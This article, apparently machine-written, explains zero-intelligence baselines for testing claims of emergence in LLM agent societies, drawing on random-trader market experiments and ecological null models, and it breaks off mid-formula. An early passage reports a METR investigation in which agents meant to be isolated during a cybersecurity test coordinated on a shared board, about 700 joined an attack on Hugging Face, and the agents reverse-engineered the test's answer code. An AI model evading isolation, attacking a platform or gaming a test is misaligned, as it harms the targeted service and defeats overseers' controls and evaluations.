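# Zero-intelligence baselines for claims about emergent behavior in AI agent societies

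## Agent societies and the baselines for testing them

A zero-intelligence baseline is a simulated population whose members choose at random or follow one short fixed rule. Researchers compare it with a population of AI agents to test whether a pattern, such as a shared convention or an efficient market, requires the agents' intelligence. The name comes from economics, where Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder compared human traders with programs that bid at random in 1993. Researchers now also use the method to test reports that groups of large language models form norms, cooperate or collude.

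### Agents and societies

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces more text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as such a model plus a "harness", which is ordinary code that builds the prompts, keeps track of past events, calls outside tools and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without human intervention. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that behaviors such as negotiation and deception rarely come from the model alone, and appear once it has memory, a setting and other agents to respond to.

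Experimenters often use the term "agent society" loosely to mean a population of LLM agents whose actions affect one another over time. The best-known example is a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, where 25 agents with written personas and growing memories kept daily routines, gossiped and held a Valentine's Day party. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, is much larger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a society of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. It reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

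### Three claims in one word

Emergence usually means that a group-level pattern arises from local interactions without central direction. Some authors ask for more. The survey *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, reserves "collective intelligence emergence" for qualitatively new abilities that no single agent could achieve, and the definition remains in dispute. Whatever the definition, a report of emergence can carry three separate claims:

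- **The pattern claim:** the group shows a regularity beyond what chance would give.
- **The interaction claim:** the agents' dealings with one another produced that regularity.
- **The intelligence claim:** producing it took the abilities that a language model brings, such as understanding, planning or inference about others.

The Valentine's Day party shows how the pattern, interaction and intelligence claims differ. A user's prompt introduced the idea, agents passed invitations around, and several of them turned up at the right time. That gathering is enough to support the pattern claim. The interaction claim needs more evidence, because agents that share one underlying model might all look for a party on February 14 without being invited. To test it, a researcher would have to block the invitations and see whether the guests still came. Even if they stayed away, a crude program with the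 rule "pass on every invitation, and attend every party you hear of" might have filled the room just as well. The intelligence claim would then lose its support, but the other two would still hold.

For this reason, a mindless baseline mainly tests the intelligence claim. A pattern is still real if rule-following agents reproduce it. If they reproduce it only when they can interact, the result strengthens the interaction claim, because little else in such simple agents could produce the pattern. Their success shows that a pattern of that kind does not require intelligence, but not how the LLM agents produced theirs. If random agents fail to reproduce a pattern, that is only limited evidence that it requires intelligence, because a slightly better rule might reproduce it, or it might come directly from the model's training data.

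Some cases hardly need such a baseline. METR found that the agents on the message board reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. This directly supports the interaction claim. The evidence for intelligence is that within hours the agents had reverse-engineered the code that generated the test's answers, which nobody would expect of a program issuing random commands. Baselines matter most when the pattern is simple, such as a shared name, a stable price or a rate of cooperation.

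### What each comparator removes

A null model keeps chosen features of a system but leaves out the mechanism under test, to show what would appear without it. Researchers studying agent societies use several null models, along with two reference points (the equilibrium and the human group) that are not strictly null models.

| Comparator | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | The rules of the game and the permitted actions | Preferences, memory and any response to others |
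| Constrained random choice | The rules plus one stated limit, such as a budget | Everything in the agent except the limit |
| Fixed rule | The environment and one short, fully specified rule | Language, background knowledge and open-ended reasoning |
| Shuffled data | The recorded actions | One link, such as who received which feedback |
| Theoretical equilibrium | The payoffs, and best replies by every player | Mistakes, learning and history |
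| Single agent | The task and the total computing budget | Interaction |
| Human group | The task and the group setting | The language model |

Agents that follow fixed rules are the most transparent baseline, provided that they are tested in the same environment as the LLM agents. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) studies deception in a sustainability game and runs both kinds of agent in the same environment, over the same range of settings. Its rule-based agents act on explicit numerical preferences for production and attack. Within a run they all have the same preferences, so a difference between two runs under the same settings can be traced to the rule rather than to a mix of agents with different preferences.

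Shuffling recorded data provides a baseline without additional agents. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of LLM agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl then scrambled the record in two ways. Reassigning guesses among the agents removes any stable individual roles. Shifting the agents' series of guesses in time preserves each agent's habits but removes the alignment between agents. If a supposed sign of coordination survives the time shift, the agents' separate habits are enough to explain it.

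A single agent serves as comparator when the group has a job to do. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose the ratio

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

where Φ_M is the group's performance and Φ_S is the best that one agent can achieve with the same total budget, counted in tokens, sampling steps or tool calls. A ratio of 1 is the null hypothesis that interaction adds nothing. The fixed budget is the important part, because ten agents usually consume far more computation than one and may do better for that reason alone. The ratio presupposes a score, however, and a naming convention has none. It also measures whether interaction helped, which is narrower than whether interaction had an effect: a group that herds its members into a wrong answer has a ratio below 1, and interaction caused the failure.

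An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. It describes how perfectly rational players would behave, so a departure from it shows only that the agents are not perfectly rational. The departure might come from coordination, slow learning or error, and random agents also depart from equilibrium.

Comparing agents with human groups tests whether they behave like people. *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* compares LLM players with records of 985 human games of Dungeons & Dragons, and finds less creativity and more cohesion among the LLMs. It includes only seven simulated games, so the result is preliminary. Resemblance at the group level can also mislead. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares LLM agents with people in a repeated cooperation game on a network, and finds that the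 agents could match the collective course of cooperation without matching the spread of individual behavior behind it. Replacing some of the LLM agents with random ones brought the simulation closer to the human data on certain measures, including how synchronously cooperation rose and fell. The paper warns against treating this as a correction that makes the model human-like, but the result does show that adding noise can improve the fit to human data.

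### The logic of a null test

To test a pattern against a null model, a researcher chooses a statistic, a single number that captures the pattern, and decides which features of the data to hold fixed. A computer then generates many data sets that share those features but are otherwise random. The values of the statistic in these data sets form the null distribution. Finally, the researcher compares the value from the real data with that distribution.

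Take an imaginary forum on which 62 of 100 agents return to the topic of whichever of their posts earned the most votes. The figure means little by itself, since agents return to old topics anyway. To test whether votes steer them, a researcher can shuffle the votes among each agent's own posts 999 times and recount after every shuffle. Suppose the shuffled counts average 50, with a standard deviation of 4. The z-score gives the distance between the real value and the null average in units of that standard deviation:

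z = (observed value − null mean) / null standard deviation = (62 − 50) / 4 = 3

The p-value is, roughly, the share of null data sets at least as extreme as the real one. *The Granularity Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent social roles, applies the usual formula with 20,000 shuffles:

p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

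If one of the 999 shuffles on the forum reaches 62, p is 2/1000, or 0.002. The added 1 counts the real data as one possible arrangement, so p can't be zero. A p-value shows how rare the observed value would be under the null, while a normalized score shows how far it lies from what the null predicts. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, a paper on brain networks, calls the first use inference and the second benchmarking.

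What a permutation test measures depends on what the shuffle holds fixed. Shuffling votes within each agent's posts preserves the difference between popular and unpopular agents, which shuffling across the whole forum would erase. If that difference were erased, a small p-value might only reflect that some agents are both popular and repetitive.

Even a well-chosen shuffle relies on assumptions. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption of the statistical model were correct. A small p-value therefore signals that something in the model is wrong, but not what. On the forum, recent posts might earn more votes, and agents might continue whatever they wrote last. The shuffle would then give a small p-value even though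 no agent had reacted to a vote.

A large p-value is even easier to misread. It means that the data would not be unusual under the null, but the same data may be equally compatible with many other hypotheses. Greenland and colleagues point out that any p-value below 1 implies that some other hypothesis fits the data better than the null does. For example, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of LLM simulations, reran a "telephone game", in which agents pass a message down a chain, but removed the original instruction to be accurate. The result did not differ significantly from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079). Yet the estimated coefficient for that comparison was 0.044, larger than the highly significant 0.011 for the comparison between the rerun and the original experiment. The larger estimate was less precise, so the test does not show that uninstructed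 agents behave like agents told to distort the message. Large simulations carry the opposite risk, because enough runs will make a trivial difference significant, and there the effect size is more informative than the p-value.

LLM agents are harder to test against a baseline because the observed value can vary as much as the null. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave one model the same persona in different formats, such as plain prose and a table, and had it play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Changing only the format moved the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. A player who flips a coin cooperates half the time, and two rates 76 points apart must fall on opposite sides of one half, so the same model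 would look far more cooperative than chance in one format and far less in another. In a second model, the same change moved the rate by 1 point. A comparison with a baseline therefore needs several wordings and several LLMs before it can support a general claim.

### How recent overviews judge the evidence

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, set a much higher bar for the word "society" than most experimenters do. They require four properties:

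- **Individualized objectives:** each agent pursues its own interest or its user's, even against the system's goal.
- **Rules and governance:** shared constraints fix what agents may do and what follows from a violation.
- **Autonomy:** the agents themselves make the decisions.
- **Scale and complexity:** a large population interacts for long enough to produce patterns irreducible to its members.

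By this standard, no valid agent society exists yet. Park's town was small and its agents shared cooperative goals. AgentSociety, a simulation with 10,000 agents, is large enough, but its agents have cooperative objectives and its designers fix the rules. Experiments with the naming game, in which paired agents try to settle on the same name, use near-identical agents and few options. Many LLM markets have only two sellers and a rigid protocol. On Moltbook, public traces do not show how much of the activity comes from the agents and how much from their users' prompts.

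The list is useful for describing what a given experiment leaves out. It is less useful as a test of emergence, because the fourth property requires a population's patterns to be irreducible, which is what the test is supposed to establish. The autonomy requirement also excludes zero-intelligence agents by definition. Lee and colleagues regard trading programs that execute fixed strategies as a society of the firms that run them. That may be the right use of the word "society", but if such programs reproduce a pattern found among LLM agents, the pattern did not depend on autonomy.

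In another overview, Van Duijn and colleagues question the evidence itself. They see a "thin line between emergence and retrieval" because LLM agents that converge on a norm may have worked it out together or recalled it from their training data. Their example is Project Sid, in which researchers placed up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft and observed farmers, guards and taxation. Human writing contains many descriptions of all three.

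*The PIMMUR Principles* reports that 91.1% of 576 simulations in 350 papers broke at least one of six rules of sound design. Two of these rules are that prompts should not steer agents toward the result and that agents should not recognize the experiment. Leading models identified the experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. They also judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered the agents excessively, but this is an average across models that disagreed widely, with one passing 73.1% of the simulations and another 28.0%. In five reproductions, several reported effects shrank or disappeared, while a pattern of network growth survived. The audit examines whether simulations are valid evidence about human society. It does not test whether the results depend on the agents' intelligence, since a simulation could satisfy all six rules and still produce only what random agents would.

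Researchers disagree about how much a baseline can settle. One view in experimental economics is that the rules of a market often produce the results that observers credit to the traders, and that comparison with random agents shows how much is left to explain. Ecologists, after a long dispute of their own, warn that a badly built null model can hide the mechanism it was meant to reveal. Complexity scientists prefer to measure emergence directly, through the information that the parts of a system jointly carry about its future. Critics of LLM simulations look first at the model and the prompt, and suspect that many agent societies repeat material from the training data or the prompt.

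## The case that market rules do the work: traders who bid at random

Economists reasoned about mindless agents long before they could simulate them. Under the law of demand, people buy less of a good when its price rises. Textbooks derive this by assuming that consumers choose the best basket of goods they can afford, but in 1962 Gary Becker showed that much weaker assumptions are enough.

Becker considered two kinds of irrational consumer (Peck, 2004). One tries, out of inertia, to keep buying whatever it bought before, and the other chooses at random. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) describes random consumers as picking any affordable basket with equal probability and reports that their average demand still slopes downward.

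Suppose a household spends exactly $100 on apples and bread, divided at random. If apples cost $1 each, it buys between 0 and 100 of them, and 50 on average. If the price rises to $2, it can afford at most 50 and buys 25 on average. Part of that fall occurs because the household has become poorer, so economists also calculate "compensated" demand, the amount bought when income is raised enough to afford the old average basket. With the required income of $150, the household can buy up to 75 apples and averages 37.5, which is still fewer than 50. The household never compares one basket with another, so the budget produces the whole effect.

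Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) quotes the line but cautions that a downward-sloping demand curve does not establish that goods are allocated efficiently. Israel Kirzner had already objected in 1962 that a market cannot reach equilibrium if everyone accepts the going price. As Econlib summarizes his argument, at least some people must act purposefully. Becker did not explain where prices come from. His model relied on the traditional fiction of an auctioneer who calls out prices until supply equals demand.

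### The 1993 experiment

Gode and Sunder replaced the fictional auctioneer with a real trading procedure, the continuous double auction. Buyers announce bids and sellers announce asks at the same time, and a trade occurs as soon as a bid meets or exceeds an ask. Vernon Smith had found in 1962 that people trading under these rules soon settle near the equilibrium price, where buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. Economists generally attributed this to the traders' pursuit of profit.

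The random traders began as an entry in a classroom contest. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls teaching a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon after the stock market crash of 1987. The students first traded by hand, and prices quickly settled in the low $80s, close to the predicted range of $82 to $86. They then wrote trading programs. The programs had little in common with one another or with the way the students had traded, but prices still reached the predicted range, with more volatility. When the students asked for a program to compete against, Gode and Sunder wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value for the good. A market of twelve copies of this program realized about 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually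 the same as the human market, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

Gode and Sunder (1993) compared three kinds of market under five patterns of supply and demand. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design. Each market had twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers, who knew only their own values or costs. The human traders, graduate business students, had four minutes per trading period, and the programs had 30 seconds. Each trade took place at the earlier of the buyer's and seller's quotes and canceled all other outstanding quotes.

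Gode and Sunder used two kinds of random trader. Unconstrained traders (ZI-U) quoted any whole number from 1 to 200, even if the trade would lose money. Constrained traders (ZI-C) also quoted at random, but never bid above their value or asked below their cost. Gode and Sunder compared human traders with ZI-C traders to isolate the effect of strategy, and compared ZI-C with ZI-U traders to isolate the effect of what they called market discipline.

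| Traders | Allocative efficiency | Prices | Profit dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Close to 99% | Settle near equilibrium | Tends weakly to fall from day to day |
| ZI-C | Close to 99% | Volatile, but end each period near equilibrium | Does not fall from day to day |
| ZI-U | Below 90% | Do not converge | Significantly higher than in the other two markets |

Allocative efficiency is the total gain that traders realize as a share of the largest total possible. Profit dispersion measures how far individual profits lie from those that equilibrium theory predicts:

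profit dispersion = √( Σ (aᵢ − πᵢ)² / n )

where aᵢ is trader i's actual profit, πᵢ is the trader's profit in equilibrium and n is the number of traders. Efficiency and dispersion can move independently. If a buyer pays $20 too much, the seller gains the same $20, so efficiency stays the same and dispersion rises. Dispersion is where people did better than the random traders. It tended to shrink over successive days in the human markets, which Gode and Sunder attributed to memory or strategy, while ZI-C traders began every day as ignorant as the day before.

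Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency derives largely from the structure of the auction, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

### A market small enough to work by hand

A market with two buyers and two sellers shows how random quotes can produce high efficiency. The buyers value the good at 10 and 6, the sellers' costs are 3 and 9, and each trader wants to trade one unit. The best outcome is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 3, which gains 7. The other two should stay out, because a trade between them would lose 3. If all four trade regardless of loss, the total gain is (10 + 6) − (3 + 9) = 4, whoever trades with whom, and efficiency is 4/7, or 57%.

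Now suppose the traders quote at random but refuse losses. A random buyer meets a random seller. The buyer's bid is uniform between 0 and the buyer's value, and the seller's ask is uniform between the seller's cost and 12. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, the two trade and leave. Random pairs keep meeting and drawing fresh quotes until no profitable pair remains.

For a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c, where v is larger than c, the chance of a trade at any one meeting is

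P = (v − c)² / (2 × v × (12 − c))

A pair's P is the area in which the bid exceeds the ask, divided by the area of all possible quotes. All pairs are equally likely to meet, so a pair's chance of making the first trade is its P divided by the sum of all the Ps, which is 67/180.

| Buyer and seller | Gain from trade | Chance of trading when they meet | Chance of trading first | Total gain at the close |
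|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 7 | 49/180 (27.2%) | 49/67 (73.1%) | 7 |
| 6 and 3 | 3 | 15/180 (8.3%) | 15/67 (22.4%) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 10 and 9 | 1 | 3/180 (1.7%) | 3/67 (4.5%) | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 6 and 9 | −3 | 0 | 0 | – |

If the buyer at 6 trades with the seller at 3, the buyer at 10 and the seller at 9 can still gain 1 from each other, and they eventually do. The total is then 4. The same total results if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9 first. The expected gain is therefore

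(49/67 × 7) + (18/67 × 4) = 415/67 ≈ 6.19

and expected efficiency is 6.19/7, or about 88%.

The rise from 57% to 88% has two causes. If the three profitable pairs were equally likely to trade first, the expected gain would be (7 + 4 + 4)/3 = 5, for an efficiency of 71%, so refusing losses accounts for the rise from 57% to 71%. The rest comes from the quotes. The pair with the most to gain has the widest overlap between possible bids and asks, so it usually trades first, even though neither trader looks for the best partner.

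The result depends on traders repeatedly drawing new quotes. If every trader drew one quote and had to keep it, expected efficiency would be below a third, since even the best pair's quotes cross only 27% of the time. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's original results and finds that they also depend crucially on a previously unnoticed market rule under which traders keep drawing new quotes.

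High efficiency does not require accurate prices either. In this market the equilibrium price lies between 6 and 9, where only the buyer at 10 and the seller at 3 want to trade. Efficiency would be 100% if those two traded at any price from 3 to 10.

### Which rules matter

Gode and Sunder, who invented the random traders, used them in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (1997) to measure the effect of individual market rules. A market can lose potential gains in three ways: traders trade at a loss, they fail to agree on profitable trades, or someone who would not trade at the equilibrium price displaces someone with more to gain.

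Traders who can recognize and refuse a bad offer avoid trades that lose money, and repeated bidding helps them agree on profitable ones. According to Sunder, an auction among random traders that stops after one round has an expected efficiency of 50%, and further rounds raise the lower bound to 81%.

Displacement depends on how the market ranks offers. Suppose that a seller has one unit that costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of buyers value it at some smaller amount β. If the seller picks a buyer at random, a member of the crowd almost always gets the unit, and efficiency is close to β, which can be close to zero. Now suppose that the highest bid wins and is binding. With so many random bids from the crowd, the best of them is very close to β. The buyer who values the unit at 1 bids uniformly between 0 and 1 and beats the crowd with probability 1 − β. Expected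 efficiency is therefore

E = (1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²

This expression is lowest, at 75%, when β = ½. It is higher for smaller β because the crowd rarely wins, and for larger β because little is lost when the crowd wins. Sunder gives the same 75% as the lower bound for a market with binding bids and priority for the highest bidder. When sellers can also quote prices, the bound rises to 81%, because an inefficient trade then requires both the high-value buyer's bid and the seller's ask to be below the crowd's best bid.

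Other rules have smaller effects. Collecting quotes before matching them raises efficiency but makes the market slower to find a price. Showing quotes to everyone also raises efficiency, because traders with more to gain can outbid the rest sooner. All these results come from changing a rule while the traders keep bidding at random, an experiment nobody could run on people.

### Random orders in real data

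Random bidding also explains some results that researchers had credited to human strategy. For example, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should in theory have no effect, since nobody needs to trade at prices that high, but it does affect laboratory markets. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that random traders account for many, though not all, of the discrepancies between theory and experiment (five of seven, by Ladley's count). A ceiling cuts off the highest random asks, which lowers the average ask even if traders don't change their behavior. Earlier researchers had thought that people adjusted their strategies to the ceiling.

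The most ambitious test, *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005), modeled the London Stock Exchange's order book, the list of offers not yet matched. Impatient traders in the model place market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. Patient traders place limit orders at randomly chosen prices, and these stay in the book until they are matched or canceled. Farmer and colleagues used the exchange's records to estimate how often orders arrive, how large they are and how often traders cancel them. The model used these estimates to predict the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best ask, and the rate of price diffusion, or how quickly the price wanders. According to Ladley, the model explained 96% of the variance in the spread and 76% in price diffusion.

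These are high figures for a model without strategy, but its inputs came from real traders. If investors react to bad news by rushing to sell, their reaction enters the model as a higher rate of market orders. The result therefore shows that the spread can be calculated from the flow of orders without knowing why traders placed them, but not that they traded without strategy.

The failures of random order-book models are also informative. In two early models, by Bak and colleagues and by Maslov, price changes reversed much more often than they do in real markets. The Hurst exponent, the usual measure of this tendency, is ½ for a random walk and lower when prices tend to turn back. Ladley reports that both models gave ¼, against a typical 0.6 to 0.7 in financial data. A later model by Ladley and Schenk-Hoppé reproduced the tendency of similar orders to follow one another, so they attributed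 it to the market's rules. But they attributed the relative frequency of different types of order to strategic choices.

### Prices in lopsided markets

The 1993 result covered both efficiency and the convergence of prices to equilibrium, and most of the criticism concerns prices. In 1997 Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price among random traders can differ significantly from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric. They could also predict the size of the difference from the probabilities of different quotes. Ladley notes that the supply and demand curves in the 1993 experiment were roughly symmetric, which places the average random price near equilibrium without the traders aiming for it.

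Random traders can appear to match the theory perfectly if efficiency is the only measure, even when their prices are wrong. Suppose, as an extreme case, that ten sellers each have a cost of 50 and five buyers each value the good at 100. Half of the sellers cannot sell, so competition should push the price down to 50. Random sellers never undercut one another on purpose. They ask at least 50 and usually more, so the average price stays above 50 however many days the market runs. Efficiency still reaches 100% once all five buyers have bought, because every possible trade yields the same gain of 50.

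Cliff and Bruten then asked how much intelligence traders would need for their markets to behave like human ones. Each of their "Zero Intelligence Plus" (ZIP) traders sets its price using a profit margin, which sellers add to their cost and buyers subtract from their value. After every quote or trade, a ZIP trader moves its margin part of the way toward a target based on that event, with some momentum from earlier changes. Markets of ZIP traders behave like human markets under a wider range of supply and demand than markets of ZI traders do, including some conditions in which ZI traders fail to converge.

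This improvement makes ZIP traders less useful as a baseline, as Ladley points out. If ZIP traders reproduce a pattern, the cause may be the market's rules, the learning, or both. But ZIP traders do provide an upper limit on the intelligence that a pattern requires. In the lopsided market, that limit is still very low, at one adjustable number per trader.

### When supply and demand never run out

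Even when ZI prices appear to converge, the cause may differ from that in human markets. In *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999) traced the random traders' convergence to the order in which traders leave the market. Those with the most room to bargain tend to trade and leave first, which narrows the range of possible prices for the rest. In one of their examples, the six buyers who should trade have values of 140, 125, 110, 95, 80 and 65, and the six matching sellers have costs of 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The buyer at 140 and the seller at 30 are the most likely pair to trade first, and they could agree on any price from 30 to 140. When only the buyer at 65 and the seller at 55 remain, the price must lie between 55 and 65, close to the equilibrium of 55 to 60. Economists call this sequence the Marshallian path, after Alfred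 Marshall, and random traders follow it loosely.

Brewer and colleagues designed a market in which this could not happen. Whenever a participant used an opportunity to buy or sell, or left it unused for two minutes, the computer passed it to someone else. Supply and demand therefore stayed constant however many trades took place. Groups of sixteen Caltech students traded in this market for two to three hours without knowing that the opportunities were being passed on. The researchers also simulated about 1.5 million random trades in each of six such environments.

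In the environment with an equilibrium of 55 to 60, the results were as follows:

| Traders and market | Trades | Average price | Variance of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, constant supply and demand | First 100 | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| Humans, constant supply and demand | Last 93 | 63.4 | 6.5 |
| ZI, constant supply and demand | All | 78.3 | 675 |
| ZI, ordinary market | All | 67.0 | 531 |
| ZI, ordinary market | Last of each period | 52.6 | 152 |

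The students' prices moved toward equilibrium and their variance fell by a factor of 13. When the experimenters changed supply and demand without warning, prices moved toward the new equilibrium. Random traders showed no such trend and could not have, because each trade was an independent draw from the same distribution. In the ordinary market, random traders' prices do become less variable by the end of a period, as Gode and Sunder had found.

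The students' last trades averaged 63.4, above the predicted equilibrium range of 55 to 60. In another environment with the same equilibrium but a steeper demand curve, prices settled at about 76. Brewer and colleagues predicted prices better by weighting each value and cost by how often it had come up for trade. The same calculation also came close to the average price among random traders, a similarity they found puzzling. Market rules may therefore partly explain the average price, while people's learning draws individual trades toward it.

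This experiment weakens the claim that market rules explain price convergence among people, but it does not affect the claim about efficiency in the ordinary double auction, which Brewer and colleagues did not dispute.

### Who refuses the losing trade?

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper published in a journal in 2021, Gjerstad and Shachat also attacked the efficiency claim. Gode and Sunder had described the rule against losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes on its traders. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that no market imposes such a rule. An exchange may reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more money than the buyer has, but the rule in the experiment stops a buyer from bidding more than the good is worth to that buyer. Market organizers do not know this value and have no reason to care about it. To enforce the rule, they would have to question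 buyers about their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate it.

The four-trader market shows why this distinction matters. Suppose each buyer has a true budget constraint, with 12 to spend and freedom to bid anything up to that amount, while the sellers still refuse losses. The buyer who values the good at 6 can now buy from the seller whose cost is 9. If the market stays open until everyone has traded, efficiency falls back to 57%. The efficiency gain came from the buyer's refusal to pay more than 6 for something worth 6, and the budget contributes nothing.

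Gjerstad and Shachat prove that the constraint is equivalent to "individual rationality", meaning that an agent only proposes trades that leave it no worse off. On this reading, the comparison between ZI-C and ZI-U traders shows the opposite of what Gode and Sunder concluded, because both markets had the same rules and only the traders who behaved more rationally achieved high efficiency. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation* also concludes that zero-intelligence agents are more rational than most researchers had believed, because they improve their position even though they don't maximize it. Ecologists similarly argued over whether null models of species still contained the competition they were supposed to leave out.

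In 1975 Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter showed that agents who keep making random proposals, and propose only trades that do not harm themselves, reach a Pareto optimal allocation in finite time, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Gjerstad and Shachat regard the 1993 result as a special case of this theorem.

Gjerstad and Shachat measured how widely trade prices varied within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 among ZI-C traders, 1.70 among people, and 1.74 among traders with a simple form of learning. The learning traders estimate from past quotes how likely others are to accept a given price, then choose the price with the highest expected profit. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that nobody would say a wheat market had converged if contracts sold for $624, $371 and $736 during a day and the last one happened to sell near the equilibrium price.

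### The defenders' replies

Sunder answers that the no-loss condition is so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from the budget and settlement rules that markets impose anyway. In this view, choosing at random among acceptable options is at best an extremely weak form of self-interest. Sunder also openly assumes that traders are free to refuse offers and "have the judgment to avoid losses". Because judgment is a property of traders, Sunder largely concedes that the constraint belongs to them rather than to the market rules. This does not undermine the more surprising part of the original claim, that the auction reached 99% efficiency with traders that never accepted a loss but could not remember, learn or maximize profit.

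High efficiency depends on both the traders' refusal of losses and the market's rules. In Sunder's model, random traders who avoid losses have an expected efficiency of 50% when they get only one round of quotes. They do well when the rules let them try again and give priority to the best offers. So Gjerstad and Shachat's conclusion that individual rationality is both necessary and sufficient for an optimal allocation also needs a qualification.

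Sunder's reply on prices is more modest. In his view, the random model describes early trading well and equilibrium theory describes where trading eventually leads. He suggests that the two work better together than either does alone. This is compatible with Brewer and colleagues' findings, but accepting it means giving up the idea that market discipline alone explains why prices converge when people trade. Sunder adds that the random traders were never meant as an accurate model of people.

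The defenders have also tested whether the efficiency result extends beyond one simple market. It holds in an economy with two goods, where random traders come close to Pareto optimal allocations. In related work by Jamal and Sunder, traders who relied on biased rules of thumb reached the same equilibrium as traders who used probabilities correctly. But efficiency declined when Bosch-Domenech and Sunder linked several markets and let traders hold inventories between them.

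### What equal efficiency allows one to conclude

The 1993 experiment shows that traders in a continuous double auction can reach high allocative efficiency with no intelligence beyond refusing to trade at a loss. Random programs that followed this rule matched the 99% efficiency of business students. The result covers only one statistic in one type of market, and it does not show that the students traded without strategy.

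When random traders already realize 99% of the possible gains, better traders can add at most one percentage point, so efficiency can hardly be used to distinguish skilled traders from random ones. People and random traders did differ in price variance, profit dispersion and their response to a sudden change in demand, none of which has such a ceiling here. In a test of LLM agents in double auctions, we would likewise learn very little about the agents from high efficiency alone.

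Intelligence can also benefit a trader without changing the total gains from trade. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman started with markets in which every trader used some version of the zero-intelligence strategy, and a learning algorithm found strategies that earned more. A clever trader may be taking a larger share of gains that the market would have produced anyway, and a measure of total gains cannot show this.

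## The case that null models can mislead: the dispute in ecology

Gjerstad and Shachat objected that random traders still contained rationality. Ecologists raised a very similar objection to null models in a dispute that began over island birds and lasted more than twenty years.

In 1975 Jared Diamond reported that, among the birds of the Bismarck Archipelago near New Guinea, only certain combinations of similar species lived together on an island. In the most striking cases, an island might have one of two species but never both. Diamond called this a checkerboard distribution and attributed it to competition, with each species keeping its rival out.

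Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff asked in 1979 what such communities would look like without competition. They used a computer to shuffle species among islands, found that many real archipelagos resembled the shuffled ones, and concluded that nobody could infer Diamond's rules from the patterns. In 1982 Diamond and Michael Gilpin replied that the shuffle had competition built into it. They also argued that Connor and Simberloff's analysis supported the opposite conclusion, because three of the four animal communities it covered were far from random and the test could not work on the fourth.

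### Shuffling species among islands

The raw material is a table with a row for each species and a column for each island. Gotelli (2000), in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, illustrates the method with a small invented example, where 1 means that the species is present:

| Species | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Island 4 | Island 5 | Island 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
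| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Connor and Simberloff kept both the row and column totals, so common species stay common and species-rich islands stay species-rich. Only the combinations of species that live together are random.

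A simple way to shuffle under these limits is to look for two species and two islands that form a small checkerboard, and flip it:

1 0  →  0 1
0 1  →  1 0

Species A lives on island 1 but not island 5, while C lives on island 5 but not island 1. The swap moves A to island 5 and C to island 1. A still occupies three islands, C still occupies two, and every island has as many species as before. Gotelli's program makes 1,000 swaps to break the resemblance to the original table, then records a new table after each further swap.

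The test also needs a statistic. Stone and Roberts proposed the checkerboard score, or C-score, in 1990. For one pair of species it is

C = (r₁ − S)(r₂ − S)

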